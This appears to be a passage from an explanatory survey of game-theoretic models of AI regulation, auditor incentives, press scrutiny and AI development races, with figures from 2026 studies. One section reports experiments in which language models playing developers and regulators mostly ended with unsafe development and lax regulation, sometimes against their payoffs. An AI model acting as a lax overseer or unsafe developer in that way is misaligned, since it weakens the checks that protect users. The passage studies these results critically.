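"Prefer" in the paper's title is a little strong for this evidence. The experimenters fined players who didn't fund the police, so a player who withheld the tax when all four partners paid it would save €0.50 but lose €4.00. Many people pay taxes to avoid a penalty without preferring that arrangement. The first ten rounds, when there was no fine for not paying, give better evidence of a preference. Players made little use of either system, but they used the police slightly more than peer punishment, although the model predicts that peer punishers win when there is no such fine.

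Peer punishment alone fitted the model less well. In the six groups that had only this system, most players punished in just 27% of the last ten rounds, while the model predicts that punishers dominate. However, cooperation was high and the experiment measured only punishments that took place, so it couldn't identify players who would have punished but had nobody to punish.

The police tax clearly reduced earnings. A group in which everyone contributed and nobody punished would have earned €1.05 per person in each round, and the highest average in the experiment was €0.79. Once non-funders paid fines, groups with pool punishment averaged about €0.51. This was close to the €0.55 maximum possible when everyone paid the tax, and only €0.11 more than they would have received for staying out.

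## Regulators and auditors who must be paid to look

In that experiment, a computer collected the police tax and fined every free rider. A real regulator can take the money and skip the work. An audit firm that tests a medical chatbot for a month earns the same fee as one that certifies it without testing it, as long as nobody can tell the two certificates apart.

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds such regulators to the game between users and developers. Each encounter involves one user, one developer and one regulator. Regulators, like users and developers, copy their more successful peers. An effective regulator pays ε to check properly, and a lax one pays nothing. If an effective regulator catches an unsafe developer, the developer pays a fine F and the regulator pays k to impose it. Regulators earn b_r each time a user adopts, as they would if a levy on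 AI sales funded them. An unsafe product gives the user μ times the benefit of a safe one, as in the clinic's game.

Their main settings are b_u = b_c = b_r = 4, c = 0.5, F = 1.5 and k = 0.5. With ε = 0.5 and a user who adopts, the payoffs are:

| Developer | Regulator | User earns | Developer earns | Regulator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Effective | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Lax | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
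| Unsafe | Effective | 4μ | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Lax | 4μ | 4 | 4 |

If the user refuses, a safe developer still loses 0.5, an effective regulator still loses ε, and nobody earns anything.

A lax regulator always earns more than an effective one, by 0.5 if the developer is safe and by 1 if it is unsafe. The size of the fine doesn't affect this difference, so a government can't solve the problem by raising it. Regulators become lax, developers stop paying for safety, and users adopt only if unsafe products still benefit them.

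In the table, a user who adopts an unsafe product gets 4μ whether or not the regulator catches the developer, so regulation helps users only by making unsafe development less profitable.

### Rewards for catching unsafe developers

Suppose the government pays a reward w whenever a regulator catches an unsafe developer whose product a user has adopted. Checking properly is then worthwhile if

ε < (share of users who adopt) × (share of developers who are unsafe) × (w − k).

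When everyone adopts, this is the inspection game again, with w − k as the inspector's gain. With ε = 0.5 and w = 2, the balance point has one third of developers unsafe and one third of regulators effective. The two shares circle around that point as before.

Users put up with these cycles if unsafe products are rare enough on average, which requires

ε < (w − k)·b_u / (b_u + ℓ).

In the example, users keep adopting unless their loss from an unsafe product exceeds 8, twice their gain from a safe one. But the outcome also depends on how many users adopt at first. If few do, regulators have few violations to be rewarded for catching, and they stop looking before developers improve. Alalawi and colleagues show some runs that cycle with full adoption and others, with different starting points or risks, that end with no adoption.

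### Users who ask who did the checking

The other remedy lets users learn for free whether a regulator is effective. Users then refuse any product that a lax regulator oversees, so lax regulators earn nothing.

Effective regulation, safe products and full adoption are now stable together if ε < b_r and c < F. In most of the earlier models, there was no reason to check once every product was safe. Here regulators still have a reason, because they are paid for being effective even if they never catch anyone. Neither condition depends on how much harm an unsafe product does.

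The next table shows the long-run shares that the payoffs imply for groups of 100, with β = 0.1 and rare experiments. Unsafe products are either mildly useful (μ = 0.2) or mildly harmful (μ = −0.1).

| Remedy | Cost ε | Useful: users adopt | Useful: developers safe | Harmful: users adopt | Harmful: developers safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 100% | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Reward of 5 | 0.5 | 100% | 75% | 9% | 7% |
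| Conditional adoption | 0.5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Reward of 5 | 5 | 100% | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Conditional adoption and reward of 5 | 5 | 34% | 49% | 19% | 29% |

When unsafe products are harmful, rewards alone do much worse here than under the replicator equations. If experiments are rare, every cycle includes a period when all products are unsafe. Users leave during that period, and regulators then have nobody to catch.

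At ε = 5, effective regulation costs more than the 4 that an adoption brings in, so conditional adoption can't cover its cost. A reward alone would have to exceed ε + k = 5.5 for any regulator to gain by looking. Alalawi and colleagues report that trust and safety never emerge at this cost when unsafe products do harm. The table shows slightly better results at a reward of 5, but even there, most of the time nobody adopts.

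When unsafe products are useful, conditional adoption at ε = 5 cuts adoption from 100% to 34%. Users still earn about as much as before, 0.8 per encounter, because half the products they adopt are now safe.

The near-perfect result at ε = 0.5 depends on the assumptions that information about regulators is free and that no user can adopt blindly. Suppose that all developers are safe, a share g of users check the regulator's record, and the rest adopt whatever is on sale. Being effective then saves a regulator 4g in lost income and costs 0.5, so at least one user in eight must check for the savings to cover the cost. If checking the record costs anything, blind adopters earn slightly more than careful users and gradually replace them.

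The old problem therefore recurs with regulators, but in a milder form, because one regulator may oversee hundreds of products and a user who learns its record once can use it many times. Alalawi and colleagues also suggest that regulators register their tests in advance and later explain how they dealt with surprises, which would make it easier to tell a thorough regulator from a lax one. The journal version, *Trust AI Regulation?* (2026), keeps both conclusions, including the proviso that regulation must not cost too much.

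### A market for private regulators

The assumption that regulators copy each other fits audit firms better than state agencies. A country may have dozens of audit firms but only one medicines agency, which has no domestic peers to copy.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, study a market in which regulators compete, an idea Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019. The government sets safety targets, and AI companies must hire a licensed private regulator to show that they meet them. Competition is supposed to encourage regulators to develop better tests.

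The model has 50 regulators and 50 companies. A high-quality regulator detects an unsafe company 60% of the time. A low-quality regulator never detects one, but spends 1 unit less on staff and tools. Companies see which kind they face before deciding how to behave. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and conditional companies are safe only under a high-quality regulator.

Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay regulators. A bounty rewards them for each unsafe company they catch. Pay for vigilance goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back from any regulator that misses an unsafe company. The table shows how much more a high-quality regulator earns than a low-quality one:

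| Companies are | Bounty of 1.2 | Bounty of 3 | Vigilance pay of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0.80 | −0.57 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | −1 | 0.20 |
| Always safe | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Bova and colleagues use 1.2 for both schemes, which makes the bounty look worse than it has to. Even if every company is unsafe, a 60% chance of earning 1.2 is worth only 0.72, less than the cost of being a good regulator. A bounty of 3 solves that problem but leaves a more important one. If a share s of companies is unsafe regardless of who is watching, a high-quality regulator earns

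0.6 × 3 × s − 1.

This is 0.8 when all companies are unsafe, −0.1 when half are and −0.82 when one in ten is. The regulator loses income as companies improve, even if its own work made them improve.

Conditional companies make this worse. They behave well under a high-quality regulator, so that regulator catches nobody and earns no bounty, however large the bounty is. If low-quality regulators caught even an occasional violation, they would collect all the bounties, since only their clients would break the rules.

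Paying regulators for vigilance works with conditional companies because a high-quality regulator keeps the payment when its clients are safe. If low-quality regulators detect nothing, the payment only has to exceed 1, the extra cost of high quality. In the simulations, many regulators then invested in high quality in the cases where society would benefit from more safety.

Not all of them did, and the table shows why. Under a high-quality regulator, conditional companies and always-safe companies act alike and earn the same, so either can replace the other by chance. Once companies are always safe, a regulator saves 1 by cutting its testing and still keeps its pay, and unsafe companies can then return. Similarly, defectors could spread once unconditional cooperators had replaced Tit-for-Tat players.

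Vigilance pay of 1.2 is also too low to attract high-quality regulators to a market where every company is already unsafe. A high-quality regulator oversees two competing companies and keeps its pay only if it catches both, which happens 36% of the time, so the pay would have to exceed 1/0.36, or about 2.8.

Bova and colleagues advise against paying regulators too much. In their model, society sometimes gains more from fast development than it loses from the added risk, and well-paid regulators would slow companies down in those cases too. Expected welfare jumps once the pay exceeds 1 and falls again if the pay gets too high. The argument for limiting pay weakens when AI harms people outside the industry. They find that the market improves welfare far more when this harm equals 20% of the benefit of getting new AI early, and that over-regulation is no longer an important concern when the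 harm is large enough.

### Who notices a missed violation?

Paying regulators for vigilance works only if someone discovers what they miss. Bova and colleagues assume that the government always does. If it discovers a miss only with probability d, a low-quality regulator with conditional clients keeps its pay the rest of the time, so the pay has to exceed 1/d. The pay must therefore exceed 2 if the government discovers half of all misses, and 10 if it discovers one in ten. The chance of discovery could be lower still for flaws that come to light only after an accident. Bova and colleagues accept that the government needs its own capacity to monitor AI companies, but their model doesn't include the cost of that capacity.

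The scheme also depends on companies knowing how good their regulator is. Suppose they can't tell, and the same share s of them is unsafe under any regulator. A high-quality regulator then keeps its pay with probability (1 − 0.4s)², and a low-quality one with probability (1 − s)². These probabilities differ by at most 43 percentage points, so the pay has to exceed 2.3 to attract even one high-quality regulator. If every company is safe, the probabilities are equal and no amount of pay is enough.

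When companies can see a regulator's quality, therefore, the bounty fails and paying for vigilance works. When they can't, both schemes come closer to the ordinary inspection game, in which some violations always remain. A government that pays for vigilance has good reason to publish how its auditors perform. Users also need this information for conditional adoption.

Bova and colleagues also compare the market with a government regulator that always looks. At the same detection rate, the government deterred all unsafe behaviour when society wanted safety, but the market did not. The government also punished companies when society would have preferred speed, which caused a large loss. The market did better in those cases because private regulators stop investing when they cannot deter anyone.

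This argument for markets is weaker than it looks. Regulators in the model give up when deterrence fails, which can happen even when safety is badly needed. If most of the harm falls on outsiders, companies may ignore a regulator whose work society values highly. The comparison also assumes that a state agency could never learn to stand down.

Private regulators pose practical problems under either scheme. A bounty tempts them to exaggerate or invent violations. Companies will pay more for a regulator they expect to be lenient, and Bova and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies that overlooked new risks before the financial crisis of 2007–8. A reputation system can also accidentally become a bounty if it gives the best ratings to regulators who report the most violations.

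### Reporters who investigate developers or regulators

Users could leave it to journalists to find out which regulators are doing their job. In Balabanova and colleagues' model, commentators either investigate or guess, and users either follow their recommendations or refuse every product. The paper compares a press that investigates developers with one that investigates regulators. Users who follow a commentator who investigates adopt only safe products if the press covers developers, and only products overseen by an effective regulator if it covers regulators.

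If all users follow and guesses are wrong half the time, an investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile only if the commentator's gain from being right and loss from being wrong add up to more than 1. If the investigation costs 5, they must add up to more than 10.

With a loss of 1 and a gain of 1 or 5, commentators investigate at the lower cost and guess at the higher one. The payoffs then allow the following outcomes to last, if unsafe products are mildly useful:

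| Investigation cost | Regulation cost | Press investigates developers | Press investigates regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Safe products, lax regulators | Safe products, effective regulators |
| 0.5 | 5 | Safe products, lax regulators | Lax regulators, nobody adopts |
| 5 | 0.5 or 5 | Unsafe products, users follow guesses | Unsafe products, users follow guesses |

If unsafe products are harmful, users in the bottom row refuse everything. In finite populations, Balabanova and colleagues varied how much reputation was at stake and found very similar patterns at both investigation costs. Low stakes led to guessing and more unsafe development, while high stakes could make even the expensive investigations worthwhile.

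Why do regulators become lax when the press does its job well? When reporters cover developers, proper regulation is worthwhile only if

ε < (share of commentators who guess) × (share of developers who are unsafe) × (share of users who follow) × (chance that a guess is wrong) × (w − k).

If every commentator investigates, users never adopt an unsafe product, so a regulator can't earn a reward for catching its developer and the right-hand side is zero. When w − k = 4, ε = 0.5, all users follow and all developers are unsafe, regulators still stop looking once three quarters of commentators investigate.

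The runs by Balabanova and colleagues are poor evidence for this effect, though, because their regulators would have had no reason to look even without a press. The reward for a catch is 1, so the right-hand side is at most 0.5, even if no commentator investigates and fines cost nothing to impose. The lower regulation cost in these runs is also 0.5.

Lax regulators do no harm in this model as long as reporters keep investigating, because unsafe developers sell nothing. But the market then relies on reporters alone. If a newspaper closes its technology desk, the regulators may by then have lost the staff who could take over.

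When the press investigates regulators, a regulator that fails to check developers loses its income from adoption, so regulators have a reason to do their work. Society then pays for both reporters and regulators, and the arrangement fails if regulation costs more than b_r. It suits a market where regulation is fairly cheap and a failure of the press would be dangerous. Where regulation is very expensive, reporters do more good by investigating developers directly. Balabanova and colleagues recommend that regulators and developers become more transparent, which would make both kinds of investigation cheaper.

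### Language models as users, developers and regulators

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had large language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the three roles from Alalawi and colleagues. The three players in a game always ran on the same model and could not communicate. They played either one round or ten, and in the ten-round games they could respond to each other's earlier moves.

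In single rounds, the two models departed from the evolutionary predictions in different ways:

| Users | Regulation cost | Evolutionary prediction | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't know the regulator's quality | 0.5 | Adopt if unsafe products are useful, otherwise refuse | Mostly refused, with some full cooperation if unsafe products were useful | Much like GPT-4o |
| Don't know the regulator's quality | 5 | Adopt unsafe products if useful, otherwise refuse | Mostly refused | Adopted, with safe developers and effective regulators |
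| Adopt only under effective regulators | 0.5 | Full safety and adoption | Mostly cooperated | Refused, with unsafe developers and lax regulators |
| Adopt only under effective regulators | 5 | Little or no adoption | Cooperated more than predicted | Refused, with unsafe developers and lax regulators |

Conditional adoption made GPT-4o more cooperative and Mistral Large less so, although both received the same payoffs.

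When GPT-4o played the roles over ten rounds, its developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while its users showed little trust throughout. With Mistral Large, trust and cooperation fell at first and then recovered. Overall, repeated play brought GPT-4o's behaviour closer to the evolutionary predictions.

Buscemi and colleagues also assigned personalities to one role at a time, such as a risk-averse user, an aggressive developer or a strict regulator, but only for conditional adoption with ε = 0.5 and μ = −0.1. In this setting, according to the earlier table, populations that copy success would spend over 99.9% of their time with safe products and full adoption. The language models instead mostly ended up with unsafe developers, lax regulators and users who refused to adopt.

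Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models combined the payoffs with real-world attitudes from their training data. A simpler possible explanation for some of the choices is that the models didn't follow the payoffs. When μ = 0.2 and adoption is unconditional, a user earns at least 0.8 by adopting and nothing by refusing, whatever anyone else does. GPT-4o users still mostly refused when regulation was expensive. Mistral Large regulators paid 5 for effective regulation of safe developers and got −1, when they could have had 4 by doing nothing.

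The wording of the prompt may contribute to such choices. Balabanova and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the same two models and commentators as a fourth role. Their published prompt describes each role in a sentence and then lists the payoffs for all 16 combinations of "Option A" and "Option B". It does not identify which action each option stands for, so the model has to work this out from the payoffs.

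For three of the four roles, the description lists the actions in the opposite order to the payoffs. For example, it mentions rejecting AI before adopting it, but in the payoffs Option A means adopting. A model that matched Option A to the first action mentioned would therefore give the wrong label for its choice as a user, developer or regulator. Balabanova and colleagues sensibly chose neutral labels to avoid bias from words such as "trust", but they would need to swap the labels and repeat the runs to find out whether order matters.

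In that experiment, commentators investigated when the reputational benefit was high enough. Regulators nearly always stayed lax when the press covered developers, as predicted. They also mostly stayed lax when the press covered regulators, which the evolutionary model does not predict.

An agency can use experiments like these to learn how a particular model responds to a particular description of its job. The results differed between GPT-4o and Mistral Large, which is a good reason to test any model before letting it decide which companies to audit.

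They are much weaker evidence about people or firms. A language model in the role of an auditor has no salary or licence to lose, and three copies of one model don't make up a market. The models also don't copy more successful rivals over many generations, so their choices in one round or ten can't confirm or refute a prediction about what such copying produces. Buscemi and colleagues compare choosing a model to choosing a population for a human experiment, but neither study includes human players. Paying people to play the same three roles would show whether either model resembles them, and whether auditors keep checking once their clients have become safe.

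## Developers for whom safety costs speed

A developer that spends three extra months testing a model has to pay its testers and gives its rivals three months to launch first. The developer may lose the market if its rivals skip the extra testing, but nobody falls behind if every developer does it.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the tradeoff between safety and speed as a race between two developers, who need W steps to reach a prize B, such as dominance of a market. In each round, a safe developer pays c and takes one step, while an unsafe one pays nothing and takes s steps. They share an income b each round in proportion to their speeds, and whoever finishes first takes the prize, or they split it if they tie. A developer that is always unsafe suffers a disaster with probability p_r and loses everything it has earned. One that is unsafe half the time runs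 half that risk. In each round, an unsafe developer is also found out with probability p_fo and loses that round's income.

### What safety costs in a short race

The main example has W = 100, B = 10,000, s = 1.5, b = 4 and c = 1. Two safe developers tie after 100 rounds and get 5,000 each, or 50 per round. An unsafe developer racing a safe one finishes in 67 rounds and takes all 10,000, or 150 per round. Two unsafe developers get 75 each. Income and the safety cost c change these figures by less than 3, so they can be left out:

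| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer** | 50 | 0 |
| **Unsafe developer** | 150 × (1 − p_r) | 75 × (1 − p_r) |

The real cost of safety is the prize money a developer gives up by being slow:

| Disaster risk p_r | Cost of safety if the rival is safe | Cost of safety if the rival is unsafe | Each earns if both are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
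| 0.7 | −5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 0.9 | −35 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Two developers do better if both are safe when 50 is more than 75(1 − p_r), which means

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

For s = 1.5 the boundary is 0.33. Whether imitation favours safety is a separate matter. Safety is risk dominant (better against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe) if 50 + 0 is more than (150 + 75)(1 − p_r), or

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s),

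which is 0.78 here. The two boundaries create three regions:

- Above 0.78, safety is collectively better and imitation selects it.
- Between 0.33 and 0.78, safety is collectively better, but imitation selects unsafe development.
- Below 0.33, unsafe development is better by the model's measure, and imitation selects it.

In simulations with 100 developers and β = 0.1, behaviour followed these boundaries. Han and colleagues conclude that only the middle region needs regulation.

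Even above 0.78, an industry that starts out unsafe can stay unsafe. A single safe developer among unsafe ones never wins a race, so it earns almost nothing, however dangerous the technology is. Safe developers take over such an industry only because chance occasionally produces enough of them to race each other.

The middle region widens as more developers compete. With N developers in each race, its upper boundary is 1 − 1/(N·H·s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For five developers, the upper boundary is 0.94, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from the other four. The lower boundary stays at 0.33.

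Catching unsafe developers makes little difference in a short race. Even a developer caught in every round would lose only about 2.4 per round in income and would still collect the prize. At p_r = 0.6, an expected penalty of more than 10 per round would keep a safe industry safe, but making safety worthwhile against an unsafe rival would require more than 30. Both figures are far above c, which is 1.

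### When the prize is far away

If the race takes a million rounds, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so developers compete for income. If unsafe developers are never found out (p_fo = 0), two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − p_r) each, so safety is collectively better when p_r is above 0.5. Developers that are always safe are selected over unsafe ones only if p_r is above 0.64.

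Reciprocal developers, which play Tit-for-Tat, do better. In a short race reciprocity fails, because the unsafe rival gets half a step ahead in the first round and stays ahead until it wins the prize. In a long race, the same half step means only one slightly worse round out of a million for the reciprocal developer. After that, the reciprocal developer is just as fast, so the unsafe rival can no longer take its customers, even if no regulator catches it.

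According to Han and colleagues, imitation therefore selects reciprocal developers whenever p_r is above 0.25. This threshold is probably too low, because a reciprocal developer facing an unsafe rival is itself unsafe in every round after the first, yet its payoff in the model includes no disaster risk. If it bears that risk, the threshold rises to 0.5, which is still easier to meet than 0.64. Developers in the model also see each other's moves at no cost, so reciprocal ones avoid the checking cost that undermined Tit-for-Tat.

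When an unsafe developer has a 50% chance of being caught (p_fo = 0.5), developers that are always safe win at any disaster risk (p_r), because they get the whole market whenever a rival is caught. By the model's measure, unsafe development would still be better when p_r is below 0.33. Han and colleagues infer that more risk-taking and less monitoring may be warranted in long races.

### Slowing rivals down and speeding them up

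*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe developers that can respond to what a rival did in the previous round. They can sanction an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it, or reward a safe one by sharing staff or knowledge. Either response changes the rival's speed and slows the developer that makes it.

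The next table gives the disaster risk above which safe developers that sanction are selected over unsafe ones, with s = 1.5 and W = 100:

| Speed the punisher loses | Speed the unsafe rival loses | Safety selected when p_r is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 |

(The paper's printed formula for equal losses contains 2Wr, where r is the number of rounds. The inequality just before it gives 2W/r, which the table uses.)

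Sanctions can work even when they hurt the punisher as much as the target. In the second row, the punisher stops completely. The unsafe rival still wins, but it needs 198 rounds instead of 67, so the prize is worth about 50 per round instead of 150. If each loses 1.5, neither ever finishes, and punishers do well only because they cooperate with each other.

In the last row, the sanction is effective enough, and burdens whoever imposes it little enough, for the safe developer to win the race. Safety then spreads at any disaster risk, including risks at which it is a mistake by the model's standard, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. For example, at p_r = 0.1, two unsafe developers would earn 67.5 each per round, compared with 50 for two safe ones.

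Rewards help only if they add more speed than they cost, because the condition for selecting developers that give them is

p_r > 1 − (1 + speed given − speed lost)/(3s).

Rewards that take 1.5 from the giver and add 3 to a safe rival lower the threshold from 0.78 to 0.44. But safe developers that accept rewards without giving any do better than the givers and soon replace them, after which unsafe developers can return. This weakness also prevents over-regulation, because rewards never hold back unsafe development for long where it is beneficial. In simulations with β = 0.01, sanctions usually reduced unsafe behaviour in the middle region at least as much as rewards did. Han and colleagues suggest rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high.

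### Promises that bind only those who make them

A regulator that doesn't know p_r can't tell whether a sanction would prevent disasters or hold back a harmless technology. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), developers decide whether to be subject to sanctions. Before each race, both developers can sign an agreement to race safely. It takes effect only if both sign, and only a signatory that breaks it can be sanctioned. If the other developer refuses, most of those willing to sign race unsafely too.

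With a sanction that costs each side one unit of speed, a developer earns roughly the following per round:

| What happens | p_r = 0.2 | p_r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sign and stay safe | 50 | 50 |
| No agreement, both unsafe | 60 | 30 |
| It breaks the agreement, partner doesn't sanction | 120 | 60 |
| It breaks the agreement, partner sanctions | 40 | 20 |

The agreement works by changing what a developer gets for refusing to sign. Without it, an unsafe developer could hope to win a race against a safe one. With it, a developer that refuses faces an unsafe rival, so its choice is between both being safe and both being unsafe. Signing is better when 50 is more than 75(1 − p_r), which is the same condition under which safety is collectively better. When risk is low, developers refuse to sign and nobody gets punished.

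In simulations with β = 1, developers that openly refused to sign and raced dominated at low risk. Signatories that sanctioned cheats dominated in the lower-risk part of the middle region, and safe developers that hadn't signed dominated at higher risks. When sanctions were inefficient, some cheats survived. Signatories that leave the sanctioning to others, known as second-order free riders, also make cheating easier. Han and colleagues got similar results when an outside institution imposed the sanctions at no cost to the signatories.

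The agreement requires every developer to sign and a reliable way to discover who broke it, which the model assumes is available at no cost. Unanimity is a modest requirement with two developers, but if five had to sign, any one of them could block the agreement.

### Large and small competitors

So far every developer has been equally likely to race any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) placed developers on networks where each races and copies only its neighbours. A square grid, where everyone has four neighbours, made almost no difference. In scale-free networks, where most developers have a few rivals and some (hubs) have very many, unsafe behaviour in the middle region fell considerably but didn't disappear.

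A hub's influence comes from its total earnings across all its races. Being copied by rivals raises a safe hub's earnings but lowers an unsafe hub's. For example, when p_r = 0.6, an unsafe hub with 30 safe rivals earns 30 × 60 = 1,800 per round. These high earnings lead the rivals to copy it, and its earnings then fall to 30 × 30 = 900. A safe hub whose 30 rivals copy it ends up with 30 × 50 = 1,500.

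Making hubs permanently safe strengthened the effect. In the long race, one permanently safe developer (0.1% of the population) in the largest hub was usually enough to make everyone safe, even where the model favours risk-taking.

However, the advantage of scale-free networks almost vanished when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of rivals. The result therefore depends on firms copying whoever has the largest total profit, even if that firm earns more only because it competes in more markets. This may fit an industry with hundreds of suppliers, but a handful of leading AI labs that all compete with each other look more like the original model.

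### People in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a short version of the race in pairs. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races averaged nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 units. A winner who had made only unsafe moves had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group, and this risk fell in proportion for winners who had made fewer unsafe moves.

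The base model predicts mostly unsafe play at 60% and mostly safe play at 90%, but the experiment found no significant difference between the two. Participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. The researchers had registered both effects as hypotheses in advance.

The payoffs may explain this. Against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe move is enough to win. In a nine-round race, that move carries a risk of only 10%, even in the group with the highest maximum risk. The player can then expect about 99 units, compared with 59 for being safe throughout. In the group with a 60% maximum risk, the player can expect 103 units, so the maximum risk hardly affects whether one unsafe move is worthwhile.

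The evolutionary model has the same loophole, but its developers can't use it because they never choose to be unsafe just once or twice. In the 100-round race with p_r = 0.9, two unsafe rounds would let a developer finish one round ahead of a safe rival, at a disaster risk of about 2%. The developer could even wait until rounds 98 and 99 to be unsafe, when it would be too late for a reciprocal rival to catch up. The region in which safety needs no regulation may therefore be much smaller than the 0.78 boundary suggests.

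In later, exploratory analyses, Fernández Domingos and Han found that people copied their rivals' risks. When the race was level and a participant had just been safe, the odds that their next move would be unsafe were about 80% higher if their rival had been unsafe. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had been safe, those who were behind were more likely to take risks, but this difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a participant had been unsafe and their rival safe, those who were behind were estimated to be slightly less likely to take risks.

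*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gave the same game to frontier language models, which followed more extreme policies than people did.

### Whose losses count?

Han and colleagues describe unsafe development as collectively better when p_r is below 0.33, meaning that it gives developers a higher average payoff per round.

Averaging payoffs per round favours speed. Two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones and sometimes lose it, so their average can be higher only because they finish sooner. If we count the total prize instead, safety is collectively better at any positive disaster risk, and selection favours it whenever p_r is above 0.67, whatever the value of s. An average per round suits firms that start a new race as soon as one ends, but it is much less suitable for a prize that can be won only once, as AI supremacy is in the model.

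The measure also counts only developers. Han and colleagues tested disasters that also wiped out some or all of a safe rival's earnings and found little change in the short race, which is unsurprising because a safe developer that has lost the prize has almost no earnings left to lose. They also left the payoffs of two unsafe developers unchanged, as if each were exposed only to its own disaster. If either one's disaster ruined both, safety would be collectively better above p_r = 0.18. With five developers, the threshold would be 0.08.

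People outside the race do not appear at all. Suppose a disaster strikes both unsafe developers together and costs outsiders m times the value of the prize. Safety is then better for society when

p_r > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + m).

| Loss to outsiders | Safety is better when p_r is above |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Equal to the prize | 17% |
| 10 times the prize | 3% |
| 100 times the prize | 0.3% |

Imitation still selects safety only when the risk is above 78%, because developers don't bear outsiders' losses. This undermines much of the argument about over-regulation. If outsiders would lose ten times the prize, a sanction that suppresses unsafe development at p_r = 0.1 does what it should. Voluntary agreements would still fail when the risk is below 33%, because they deliver what developers jointly prefer. The model also omits users' gains from getting a product earlier, which would favour speed.

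A catastrophe that would harm the racers themselves may not deter them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and everyone suffers the harm from a catastrophe. Each racer's payoff includes that harm whoever deploys first, so it cancels out of the decision whether to wait. A larger catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which racers deploy at an expected loss.

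Its proposed remedy, sharing the prize, would also work in the short race above. If the winner had to give the loser half the prize, an unsafe developer would get 75(1 − p_r) against any rival, and so would a safe developer that lost to it. Nobody would gain by beating a safe rival, and safety would spread whenever p_r was above 0.33.

Timing can also matter. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. Equally capable firms pause if they are only a little beyond this limit, but race if they are far beyond it.

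Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three labs using illustrative numbers. The race runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
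|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs, chosen to maximise their joint value | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Under the common rule, labs accept another month of delay if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which makes up for receiving their money later. A racing lab accepts the delay only if the reduction is at least 8.3 points. Of the difference, 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 points because delay helps its rivals win.

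The 7.5 is based on assumptions, not measurement. Gan set the importance of arriving early so that racing labs would choose to spend 50% on research, and took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario. The share of the extra risk explained by the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, but the contest accounts for only 39% if labs first have to count all the danger they create.

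More safety work does not slow the race in this model. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, the most then possible. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, from 75% to 54%. One lab slowing down alone would reduce the risk much less than a rule for all three labs.

Even the common rule is based only on what the labs themselves could lose. Including everyone else's losses from a catastrophe would justify going even slower, unless the benefits of getting the technology earlier outweighed those losses.

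## What checking, safety and penalties cost in AI in 2026

Most of the payoffs in the models so far are round numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. During 2026, AI companies and researchers published figures that correspond roughly to the checking cost ε, the safety cost c and the penalty v. Most of these figures are days of delay, numbers of staff, or shares of computing power and turnover rather than amounts of money, so comparing them takes some assumptions.

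### Reading code that an AI wrote

Software companies keep unusually good records of checking. A programmer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request, and a colleague normally reads it before the change goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized company. The company's chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI, and by April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

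The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Checking changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

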